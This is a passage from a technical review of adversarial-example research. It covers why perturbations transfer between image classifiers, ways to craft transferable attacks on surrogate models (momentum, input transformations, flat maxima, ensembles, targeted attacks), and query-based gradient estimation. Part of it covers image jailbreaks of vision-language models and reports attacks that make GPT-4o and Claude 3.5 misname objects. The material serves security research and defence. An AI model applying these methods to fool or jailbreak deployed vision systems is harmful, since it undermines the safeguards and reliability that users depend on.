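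Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can compute a transferable perturbation from the data, without a surrogate model. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST, scaled it to an ℓ2 length of 4, and used it to shift each digit towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The true digit was still obvious, although some images contained a faint trace of the other.

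### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. The method is PGD with an extra term. To attack a network f, it uses ten other networks fᵢ and steps in the direction

−[∇L(f(x + δ), t) + average of ∇L(fᵢ(x + δ), y)].

This pushes f towards the wrong class t while keeping the other ten on the true class y. All eleven were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Nakkiran tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack, and then repeated the shifted-label experiment with them. The budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2:

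| Attack | Fools f | Fools the new network | Correct label after training on the examples | Shifted label after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples are features and others are bugs, meaning quirks of one network, and that the attack method determines which kind the attacker finds. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never claimed otherwise. Their thesis was that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit useful features. They took Nakkiran's result as support, since a new network learned nothing useful from the examples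 that failed to transfer. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

The reply is convincing about transfer. An attack designed to avoid fooling ten networks also failed to fool one that the attacker had never seen, so ordinary PGD must transfer because of something that separately trained ResNet-18s share. The gradient account fits equally well, because the extra term counteracts the part of the gradient that the networks have in common. The table gives less support to the team's other argument, that networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones. They cite the 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence, but Nakkiran found the opposite preference with ordinary ℓ∞ PGD (23.7% correct labels and 40.4% shifted ones).

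It is much easier to keep an attack from fooling a second network when the attacker has access to that network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, extended the idea to different architectures, using a large perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary attack on a ResNet-50 also fooled a VGG-16 74.8% of the time. With access to the gradients of both networks, they reduced this rate to 1.2% and still fooled the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. With only a partly retrained copy of the VGG-16, they reduced it to 5.8%. On ImageNet, using such a copy reduced the rate only from 50.3% to 26.3%.

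Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data can be classified robustly. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule is robust to any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Overfitting caused the fragility in this case, and Engstrom and colleagues accept that overfitting can have this effect.

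The formal definition of a non-robust feature is a weak point of the theory. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For instance, the sum of a robust feature and a fragile pattern unrelated to the label can count as a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede this but argue that their experiments rule out such mixtures. An attack on one would reverse only the useless part and leave the robust part tied to the wrong label, so a network trained on the resulting data would misclassify clean images.

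*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, a paper from January 2026, also distinguishes two weaknesses, one from relying on non-robust features and one tied to sharp changes in the loss. It measures how much an adversarial example relies on features by how well the example transfers to networks trained from different starting weights. This is a reasonable way to sort examples, but it assumes the link between features and transfer and so cannot test it.

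### Features or copied predictions?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offers another explanation of the relabelling results. A trained network chose the labels, so they carry information about that network, and a new network may be copying it. This resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes, had it label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained on MNIST labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91% of real MNIST digits correctly.

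A network can therefore learn a lot from wrong labels without any adversarial perturbation, so the 43.7% alone is weaker evidence for non-robust features than it first appears. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying a network through its features is what they meant. Their better argument uses Nakkiran's examples. The original network assigns these the shifted labels as reliably as it does for PGD examples, but a network trained on them does not recover the original's ability to classify clean images. Copying predictions is not enough, so the images must also contain patterns that are useful beyond the network that labelled them.

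### Two fragile models that do not fool each other

If the feature account is right, two fragile models that rely on different features should not share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case by altering the MNIST task of telling 3s from 7s. On the original images, a linear and a quadratic model were both more than 98% accurate, and perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

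They then changed two pixels at the centre of every image, allowing negative values. The two pixels have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, so their product identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute that product, but a linear model can only add up weighted pixels, and neither pixel predicts the digit alone. This is the XOR problem, a standard example of a pattern that no linear rule can capture.

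Both models remained vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Ordinary gradient steps fooled the linear model, and reversing the sign of a central pixel fooled the quadratic one. (The paper describes flipping both pixels, but that would leave their product unchanged.) Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

The result shows that models trained on the same data don't necessarily learn the same features, because the type of model limits which features it can use. The result is also consistent with the gradient account. The quadratic model's gradient is concentrated on the two central pixels, where a linear model gains little by putting weight, so the two gradients should be almost perpendicular. Tramèr and colleagues designed the artifact to separate the models, and they leave open whether any natural dataset has a similar effect.

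### Perturbing the input or the representation

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) studies two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The first turns an image x into a hidden representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second uses Q⁻¹φ(x) as its representation and Qᵀw as its weights, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two transformations cancel, so the networks give the same output for every image. Any perturbation of the pixels therefore changes both outputs by the same amount.

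An attacker who could add a perturbation r directly to the representation would change the first output by w · r and the second by w · (Qr). If w = (1, 0), r = (0.5, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, then Qr = (0, 0.5), so the first output rises by 0.5 and the second does not change.

Suppose Q is a random rotation or reflection and the perturbation is the best ℓ2 attack on the first network. The share of the effect that carries over is then the cosine of a random angle, which is as likely to be negative as positive and has an average absolute value of about √(2/(πH)). With H = 512, this average is 3.5%, and the chance that more than 20% carries over in either direction is below one in 10,000.

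The result about pixels follows almost directly from the assumption that the two functions are identical. Separately trained networks never compute exactly the same function, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. The proof does not explain why these networks respond similarly to perturbations, though shared features are one possible reason.

They tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, which had about 95% accuracy and differed only in their random seeds. They used one, three, five or seven of the networks to optimise a single perturbation that would move 20 images from one class into another, then applied it to the networks they had left out. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well on the left-out networks, or slightly worse. Perturbations of hidden layers worked on the networks used to craft them but mostly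 failed on the rest. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations have not diverged much by that point. Using more networks to craft the perturbation made no apparent difference.

The experiment covers only 20 images, one pair of classes and one architecture, which is too narrow to establish a general rule about image classifiers. The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If the pixels were on a 0-to-1 scale, the smallest budget was about 64/255, eight times the usual 8/255, and the largest let the attacker replace the image completely. The pixel attacks are therefore weak evidence about perturbations that are hard to see. Hidden-layer values also have their own scale, so the budgets for the pixel and hidden-layer attacks were not comparable, even when the numbers were the same.

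### Images given to vision-language models

Jailbreaks are inputs that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, but in 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues and, separately, Rando and colleagues found that image jailbreaks barely transferred between vision-language models, which take both images and text. Gupta and colleagues tried to explain this difference. In the models they studied, an encoder extracts features from the image, a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Gupta and colleagues infer that an image acts on the language model more like a perturbation of its internal representation than like ordinary input.

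Several of their results fit this inference. Text jailbreaks crafted on two vision-language models at a time worked on some of 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. By cosine similarity, the projector's outputs for the same image differed in every pair of models they compared, although a second similarity measure was high for some groups. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the projector's output directly against the language model, the attack did transfer. Perturbations of representations also transferred between 13 versions of one language model that had been further trained in different ways. Cosine similarities between these versions' representations were above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

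However, calling an image attack a representation attack is only an analogy. An image is an input, so by the paper's proof, two vision-language models that computed the same function would share every image jailbreak. When jailbreaks fail to transfer, the models must therefore be responding to images differently. This fits the feature account, since there is no reason to expect models that have not learned similar image features to share weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues also note that other researchers have made image attacks transfer when pursuing narrower goals than a universal jailbreak, such as a particular output. Gupta and colleagues did not test models that process images and text together from the start.

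### Do the feature and gradient accounts compete?

Shared features and gradient alignment mostly explain different things. Shared features explain why the gradients of different models align, and the alignment determines how much of the damage carries over from one model to another. In the example with two values, the best rule scores an image by a + 40b, so its input gradient is (1, 40). The data alone determine that ratio, so models that learn the rule from separate samples will have nearly parallel gradients.

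Each account covers cases that the other does not. A random forest has no gradient, but it can depend on the same fragile pixels as a neural network. Shared features, however, do not explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. That asymmetry depends on details such as the smoothness of the surrogate's loss. Adam and colleagues trained MNIST networks to have opposed gradients, but the networks still shared many adversarial examples, which neither account predicted.

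Superposition is a more direct rival to the feature account. It is the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. For example, three features in a two-dimensional layer might point 120° apart, so raising one by 1 would lower the other two by 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attackers exploit this interference. Correlations in the data constrain how a network arranges its features, so separately trained networks have similar overlaps and share adversarial examples. All 1,000 attempted attacks failed on a version of the paper's simplified model without the overlap. On this account, the data still explain why networks are alike, but the weakness comes from how networks store features, which need not be fragile themselves.

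Transfer does not always depend on non-robust features either. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained surrogates rely more on whole objects and less on local textures or backgrounds, and that perturbations crafted on these surrogates fool a wide range of targets. The paper attributes this to many models using the same general features, so that disrupting them harms models across architectures. If so, transfer depends on whether the target uses the features that the attack disrupts, even when those features are relatively robust.

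## Crafting perturbations on a surrogate so that they transfer

An attack that fools the surrogate more often can transfer less well to other models. In a 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on twelve other models. Ten steps of iterated FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, while a single FGSM step fooled it on 49.2%. But the single step did better on all twelve other models, fooling them on an average of 28.7% of the images, compared with 21.7% for the iterated attack.

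The usual explanation is that the perturbation overfits to the surrogate, just as a network overfits to its training data by learning quirks that do not recur in new data. Each extra step lets the perturbation adapt further to details of the surrogate's loss that other models may not share.

The size of the perturbation may also affect transfer. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16/255. The iterated attack moves each value by 1.6/255 per step, so a value that rises in seven steps and falls in three ends only 6.4/255 from where it started. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which transfer rose with the size of the perturbation, even among attacks under an ℓ∞ limit. The benchmark does not separate this effect from overfitting.

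Most methods for improving transfer keep the PGD loop but replace the surrogate's gradient at the current image with a direction that depends less on that particular model and image.

### Momentum and neighbouring gradients

The simplest remedy is momentum, which adds up the gradients from all the steps so far:

m ← μm + g / ‖g‖₁, then δ ← δ + α · sign(m),

followed by the usual projection and clipping. The decay factor μ is often 1, so that old gradients count as much as new ones. Suppose the normalised gradients for two pixels are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) in three successive steps. Without momentum, the second pixel moves up, down and up again. With momentum and μ = 1, the running totals are (0.6, 0.4), (1.3, 0.1) and (1.9, 0.5), so both pixels move up every time.

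Momentum needs no extra gradient computations. In the benchmark, it raised the success rate against Inception-v3 from 17.7% to 37.4%, and the attack still fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of images. A variant based on Nesterov's method computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would take the image.

More steps do not necessarily make an attack transfer better. Zhao and colleagues ran three momentum attacks for up to 100 steps. The success rates of all three levelled off within 10 steps, and further steps sometimes lowered them. They recommend stopping early, whereas a white-box evaluation needs enough steps for the success rate to stop rising.

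Another approach is to average the gradient over points near the current image. As Wu and colleagues found with noisy copies, averaging removes part of the gradient that other networks do not share. Variance tuning does this indirectly. It computes

V(x) = (average gradient at random points near x) − (gradient at x),

and adds V from the previous step to the current gradient before updating the momentum. If V came from the current point instead, the two gradients at x would cancel and leave exactly the neighbourhood average. Using the previous V approximates that average. The gradient relevance attack (GRA) also samples neighbouring points, and it takes smaller steps on pixels whose direction keeps changing. In the benchmark, variance tuning averaged 52.7% and GRA 67.9%, compared with 38.3% for momentum alone.

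### Transforming the image

Instead of adding noise, the attacker can resize, shift or distort the image before each gradient computation. For N random transformations T₁ to T_N, the attack uses

g = average of ∇L(f(Tⱼ(x + δ)), y) over j = 1, …, N.

Backpropagation runs through both the transformation and the network, so g still has one entry for each pixel value in the original image. A classifier usually recognises a slightly resized photograph, so resizing followed by the classifier acts as a slightly different classifier for the same task. The attacker therefore gets something like a group of surrogates from a single network.

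The first of these methods, the diverse inputs method (DIM), randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size. The translation-invariant method (TIM) approximates the average gradient over many shifted copies by blurring a single gradient with a Gaussian kernel. Other methods average over darker copies of the image or, like Admix, blend in a faint image from another class. More recent methods act on parts of the image. For example, block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, rearranges them and rotates each one slightly.

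Liang, Cao and Xiao tested whether more varied distortions improve transfer (*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, 2026). They moved the corners of the image as if the camera had changed position. Shifting all four corners together takes two free parameters, and moving each corner independently takes eight. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the average success rate rose from 73.6% with two parameters to 75.2% with four, 76.9% with six and 80.7% with eight. Randomly mixing all four kinds of distortion raised it to 82.9%.

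More varied distortions improve transfer only up to a point. Against ConViT, a vision transformer, perspective distortion with eight free parameters succeeded on 49.3% of images. Elastic warping, which can bend the image in many more ways, succeeded on only 23.0%, compared with 13.7% for momentum alone. Very large perspective distortions also did worse than moderate ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that heavy or irregular warping degrades the gradients.

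These attacks need many gradient computations. Liang and colleagues timed several of them on one graphics card, with ten steps each. The success rates below are averages over eight undefended models, including the surrogate:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Seconds per image | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 200 | 0.73 | 77.1% |
| SID (resizing and local blending) | 200 | 1.22 | 82.2% |
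| Perspective distortion | 200 | 0.74 | 82.9% |
| Perspective mixed with SID | 200 | 0.96 | 85.5% |
| L2T | up to 2,250 | 8.13 | 90.9% |
| OPS | 2,000 | 6.31 | 93.2% |

L2T searches for the best combination of transformations for each image, and OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations. Both outperform attacks that use about a tenth as many gradients. The mixed attack is a better test of whether variety helps, because it outperformed each of its two components with the same number of copies.

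### Seeking flat maxima

A perturbation at a sharp peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the corresponding peak of the target's loss. Suppose that, along some direction, the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak that falls from 3 to 0 within a distance of 0.1, and a broad one that falls steadily from 2 to 0 over a distance of 1. The target's loss has the same two peaks, shifted by 0.2. A perturbation at the top of the surrogate's narrow peak produces a loss of 0 on the target, while one at the top of the broad peak produces a loss of 1.6. If ordinary PGD finds the narrow peak, it selects that peak over the broad one because the surrogate's loss is higher there.

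Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) looks for broad peaks by maximising the lowest loss nearby:

maximise over δ the minimum of L(f(x + δ + n), y) over all n with ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ.

The penalised gradient norm attack (PGN) instead maximises the loss minus a penalty λ‖∇L‖₂ on its slope. The exact gradient of the penalty requires second derivatives. A finite difference avoids them by comparing the gradient at x with the gradient a distance r downhill. If u is the unit vector along g(x), the attack's direction becomes

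(1 − λ/r) · g(x) + (λ/r) · g(x − ru).

When λ is smaller than r, this is a weighted average of two nearby gradients. An attack designed to find flat regions can therefore end up doing much the same thing as one designed to average out noise.

Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, extended the idea to the whole downhill path. For every point it samples, their attack computes six gradients, one to find the path and five at points along it. Its average success rate was 83.0% with a ResNet-50 surrogate, compared with 81.9% for PGN, and 61.6% with Inception-v3, compared with 60.0%. These averages include the surrogate and three adversarially trained targets. The gains over PGN are small compared with PGN's lead over variance tuning, which scored 76.4% and 54.3%.

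### Does flatness cause transfer?

Much of the evidence that flatness helps transfer is correlational. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced the MEF attack, measured the surrogate's loss around examples from nine attacks and found a very strong correlation between flatness and transfer. But many of these attacks average or otherwise steady their gradients, which could produce both the flatness and the transfer without one causing the other.

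Attacks that explicitly seek flat maxima provide somewhat better evidence, because MEF and PGN did best among the gradient-based methods in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. But these attacks change the direction of the attack as well as the flatness of the point it reaches, so their results don't isolate the effect of flatness. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, acknowledges that it has no theoretical explanation for why flatness should help.

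Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, offered one. They separate two measures of flatness within a distance ξ of the perturbed image:

- Zeroth-order flatness is the largest fall in the loss within that distance.
- First-order flatness is ξ times the largest gradient length within it.

Lower values of either measure mean a flatter region. Zhang and colleagues argue that RAP, which uses the first measure, can get stuck if its search radius is too small, and that PGN, which uses the second, can settle in a flat patch surrounded by sharp drops. They call this "deceptive flatness" and penalise a weighted sum of the two measures.

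In an ℓ2 ball of radius ξ, the loss cannot fall by more than ξ times its steepest slope, so a region that is flat by the second measure is also flat by the first. The sharp drops in this diagnosis must therefore lie outside the ball or between the few points the attack samples. A larger radius or more samples might help as much as combining the measures.

A flat region of the surrogate's loss does not guarantee that a perturbation will transfer to a target that behaves differently there. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a bound on transfer error that depends on both flatness and the discrepancy between the surrogate and the target. (It refers to minima because it minimises the negative of the loss.) The loss must also be high. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided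 Sampling* (2025) points out that an attack can gain flatness at the expense of strength. For example, a clean image that the surrogate classifies with great confidence may sit in a very flat region, but it does not cause a misclassification.

Flatness can also refer to the surrogate's weights, meaning that its training loss changes little when the weights do. In *Going Further* (2023), Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data, dividing the learning rate by ten after 50 and 100 passes. For each of nine targets, the best surrogate was the network saved between passes 51 and 55. The sharpness of the training loss dropped abruptly when the learning rate fell, then slowly rose again as transfer declined. When the learning rate was cut later, transfer peaked later, and without any cut there was no peak.

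Earlier researchers had attributed the benefit of stopping early to networks learning robust features before non-robust ones. Gubri and colleagues tested this explanation with Ilyas and colleagues' altered datasets. If it were right, a surrogate trained on mostly non-robust features should keep improving with training, and one trained on mostly robust features should get steadily worse. Instead, both peaked and declined at about the same times as the ordinary surrogate.

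Gubri and colleagues then trained surrogates to keep the loss low across an unusually large neighbourhood of weights. Attacks from these surrogates always transferred better than attacks from early-stopped ones, by up to 47 percentage points, while accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the sharpness deliberately. But *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that a closely related training method also aligns the surrogate's gradients with the target's, so flatness in the weights may work through alignment. These experiments also don't show whether a flat region around the image matters in itself.

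### Attacking intermediate features

The last layer of a network is specific to that network's decision rule, while earlier layers tend to detect patterns that other networks also use. Feature-level attacks therefore target an intermediate layer. If h(x) is that layer's output, the simplest objective is to maximise the distance between h(x + δ) and h(x).

This objective treats all features alike, including those that barely affect the prediction. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) gives each feature a weight wₖ, equal to the average gradient of the true class's score with respect to that feature over many randomly masked copies of the image. It then minimises

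Σ wₖ hₖ(x + δ),

which suppresses features that support the true class and strengthens those that count against it. The masking makes the weights less dependent on details of one image that matter only to the surrogate. The neuron attribution attack (NAA) keeps the same kind of objective but estimates importance by adding up gradients along a path to the image. The black-box feature-driven attack (BFA) takes its weights from intermediate images produced during an iterated attack, and treats positive and negative features differently.

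Comparisons of these methods disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that FIA and NAA transferred best among five feature-level attacks, while one that used only a feature distance did worse than the plain iterated attack. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) also ranked NAA first among methods that change how the attack computes its gradient. With a budget of 8/255, NAA lowered the targets' average accuracy to 79.27%. Two older feature-level attacks, TAP and NRDM, lowered it only to 93.21% and 93.17%, barely below the 93.36% under iterated FGSM. But in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, NAA's average success rate was 40.5%, only about two points above momentum alone, while BFA's was 71.6%. The choice of layer and surrogate can affect such results, so no ranking of these methods is settled.

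### Several surrogates at once

A perturbation that fools several different models is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* introduced this ensemble approach in 2016. The attack averages the probabilities that the surrogates assign to a class and perturbs the image to change that average. Later attacks often average the scores or the losses instead.

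The choice affects which surrogate gets the most attention. Let pₖ be the probability that surrogate k gives the true class, and Lₖ its cross-entropy loss. Averaging the probabilities gives the input gradient

Σ pₖ∇Lₖ / Σ pₖ,

so surrogates that still give the right answer dominate. If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.001, the first surrogate gets 99.9% of the weight. This suits an untargeted attack, which has already fooled the second one. In a targeted attack, the same formula applies with the probabilities of the attacker's chosen class, and most of the weight then goes to the surrogates that already predict it. Averaging the losses gives every surrogate a weight of 1/T, where T is the number of surrogates.

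In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a momentum attack using only the ResNet-50 as a surrogate fooled four vision transformers on an average of 22.8% of images. Adding three other convolutional networks as surrogates raised the average to 54.4%, though each step then needed four gradients instead of one. None of the transformers was a surrogate, so the gain reflects better transfer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 surrogates, from old convolutional networks to vision transformers. They attacked 100 images with a budget of 8/255, aiming at one of five classes, and tested the results on seven other models. The success rate roughly followed

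success rate = α log T + C,

where α and C are constants that depend on the target model and the setting. Every doubling of T thus adds about the same number of points, and going from 32 to 64 surrogates helps no more than going from 8 to 16, although it requires four times as many additional models. With 40 steps, 64 surrogates need at least 2,560 gradients per image.

The formula is a fit to data and must fail eventually, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Liu and colleagues also prove that the best perturbation for T surrogates approaches the best one for all models at a rate of 1/√T. The proof assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from the same population as the targets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that public ImageNet models do not meet this condition and that the theorem does not directly explain the formula.

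Adding surrogates can also make the attack stall. Liu and colleagues found that the average gradient shrank towards zero as the number of surrogates grew, because the individual gradients conflicted. Perpendicular gradients also dilute one another. With 64 perpendicular gradients of equal length, the average has a cosine of 1/8 with each, so a small ℓ2 step along it raises each surrogate's loss by only an eighth as much as a step of the same size along that surrogate's own gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore used the common weakness attack (CWA), which favours directions on which the surrogates agree.

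With only four surrogates, such refinements may not be worthwhile. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, plain averaging scored 66.8%. Of four methods meant to reconcile or reweight the surrogates, only AdaEA scored higher, at 67.1%, while SVRE scored 66.2%, SMER 65.3% and CWA 59.7%. These average scores do not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive weighting and gradient regularisation beat plain averaging. The results do not contradict those with 64 surrogates, because gradient conflict should be less severe with four.

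Transfer depends on which surrogates are used as well as how many. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2025) identifies a trade-off between making the perturbation harmful to every surrogate and keeping the surrogates diverse. It recommends using more surrogates, more varied ones and, where the attack overfits, simpler ones.

An attacker with several surrogates need not run all of them at every step. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), attacking four surrogates at every step gave an average success rate of 45.2%, took 5.4 minutes and used 18.4 GB of memory. Selecting two of the four at each step gave 44.4%, took 3.1 minutes and used 11.2 GB.

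Some of these attacks also affect commercial models that describe images. Liu and colleagues report success rates above 90% on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, using CLIP vision encoders, which match images to text, as surrogates. Liang and colleagues used only a ResNet-50 and asked each model to name the main object in 100 perturbed photographs. Their strongest combination succeeded on 75% of images for GPT-4o and 82% for Claude 3.5. They counted any answer without the true label or a synonym as a success, so these rates include any mistakes the models would make on the clean photographs. Causing a wrong description is also much easier than achieving the image jailbreaks that barely transferred between vision-language models.

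### How the methods compare

The table shows success rates for one or two methods of each kind in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The paper's average covers all 13 models, including the surrogate and five defended models. The averages for the four vision transformers, recalculated from the individual results, allow a fairer comparison because none of the transformers was a surrogate for these attacks.

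| Kind | Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Four vision transformers | Paper's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | FGSM | 49.2% | 16.0% | 30.3% |
| Plain iteration | Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 12.3% | 27.7% |
| Momentum | MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| Neighbouring gradients | Variance tuning | 99.6% | 46.7% | 52.7% |
| Flat maxima | PGN | 98.7% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Flat maxima | MEF | 99.3% | 81.6% | 77.5% |
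| Transformation | DIM | 98.7% | 40.5% | 49.6% |
| Transformation | OPS | 99.8% | 94.8% | 91.2% |
| Features | NAA | 84.7% | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Features | BFA | 98.4% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Four surrogates | Plain averaging | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.8% |
| Four surrogates | MBA | 99.8% | 71.0% | 74.1% |

MBA fine-tunes the surrogates to produce varied versions of them. An attacker can improve transfer without losing success on the surrogate, because many perturbations within the budget fool the surrogate and some transfer far better than others. OPS, for example, fools the surrogate as reliably as iterated FGSM does and fools the transformers nearly eight times as often.

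DRA, the best method that alters the surrogate, fine-tunes it so that its gradients better match the distribution of the data. It averaged 86.4%, second only to OPS in the benchmark. Another approach is to train a generator, a network that produces a perturbation in one pass. One such method, LTP, averaged 75.1%. Almost all of its computation happens during training, so it uses little compute per image when there are many images to attack.

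The benchmark also shows that newer methods often fail to beat older ones. Of the 21 gradient-based methods listed after variance tuning, ten had a lower average than variance tuning did. DEM is an early extension of DIM that averages over several sizes. Of the 15 transformation methods listed after it, seven did worse than DEM and one tied. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, which often left out strong baselines or compared a new method with one of a different kind.

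Even in this benchmark, where most untargeted attacks use ten steps, the attacks differ greatly in how many gradients they compute at each step. Some of the methods that score below variance tuning need only one. When Zhao and colleagues gave five attacks the same number of copies per step, the oldest, DIM, beat TIM, Admix, pixel scaling and variance tuning in every test. All five improved with more copies. But in the newer benchmark Admix averages 56.6% and DIM 49.6%, so a method's apparent advantage can come from the extra copies it uses.

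Results for the same attack also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both ran a ten-step momentum attack on a ResNet-50, using the same 1,000-image dataset and a budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues reported success rates of 53.4% against MobileNet-v2 and 37.4% against Inception-v3, while Liang and colleagues reported 82.7% and 53.0%. The two teams used different image sizes and slightly different step sizes. The ResNet-50's weights may also have differed, since Wang and colleagues note that a popular software library now supplies more robust ones. When a new method beats a published figure by a few points, the improvement may therefore come entirely from differences in setup like these.

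### Targeted transfer

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones even on a single model, and the need to transfer makes them harder still. Two models can have similar boundaries around the true class but different boundaries around the target class. For example, both might misclassify a perturbed image of a cat, one as a fox and the other as a lynx. That result counts as a success on both models for an untargeted attack, but on at most one for a targeted attack.

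Wang and colleagues ran several attacks with both goals, allowing 300 steps for targeted attacks instead of 10. These are the average success rates on the four vision transformers:

| Method | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | 79.6% | 73.7% |
| MBA, four surrogates | 71.0% | 40.7% |
| BSR | 77.1% | 30.1% |
| OPS | 94.8% | 23.2% |
| BFA | 73.5% | 3.7% |
| Plain averaging, four surrogates | 54.4% | 0.6% |

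A targeted attack that uses plain averaging can overfit badly to its surrogates. Plain averaging produced the chosen label on at least 98.9% of images for three of its four surrogates, but on fewer than 1% for each of the transformers. Its overall average success rate of 26.2% comes almost entirely from the surrogates.

Researchers have designed other methods specifically for targeted attacks. The logit attack, which drops the softmax and directly raises the score of the chosen class, succeeded on 10.8% of images against the same four transformers. Clean feature mixup, which blends features from unrelated clean images into the surrogate's layers during the attack, reached 42.4%. The Everywhere attack reached 49.1% by placing evidence for the chosen class in many parts of the image, so that success depends less on which parts each model relies on. M3D, a generator, reached 51.3%.

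None of them matched L2T, which was not designed for targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the state of the art among targeted transformation attacks, but it averages 41.3% in the paper, compared with 56.6% for L2T. Much of L2T's lead may come from using more computation. If it uses up to 225 copies per step here too, 300 steps could take up to 67,500 gradients per image.

Using more surrogates can also make targeted transfer practical if the attack keeps their gradients from cancelling. Liu and colleagues combined CWA with random changes to the image's frequencies. With a budget half as large, their attack achieved targeted success rates of 58% to 79% on three undefended models for the target classes "car" and "ship". Replacing the frequency changes with ordinary momentum lowered the range to 36% to 69%, so transforming the image helped even with an ensemble.

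## Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can query the target for its scores does not have to rely on transfer. The attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the loss on pairs of nearly identical images, then run PGD with that estimate. This takes many queries, because each comparison gives only one number, while a single backpropagation gives all 150,528 derivatives for a 224×224 colour image.

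### One pixel value at a time

The central difference estimates the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value i as

[L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where h is a small number and eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Each estimate takes two queries, so one full gradient of a 224×224 colour image takes 301,056, and 20 steps of PGD would take about six million. A one-sided difference, [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x)] / h, needs only 150,529 queries per gradient because every estimate shares the query at x. But its error is proportional to h, while that of the central difference is proportional to h².

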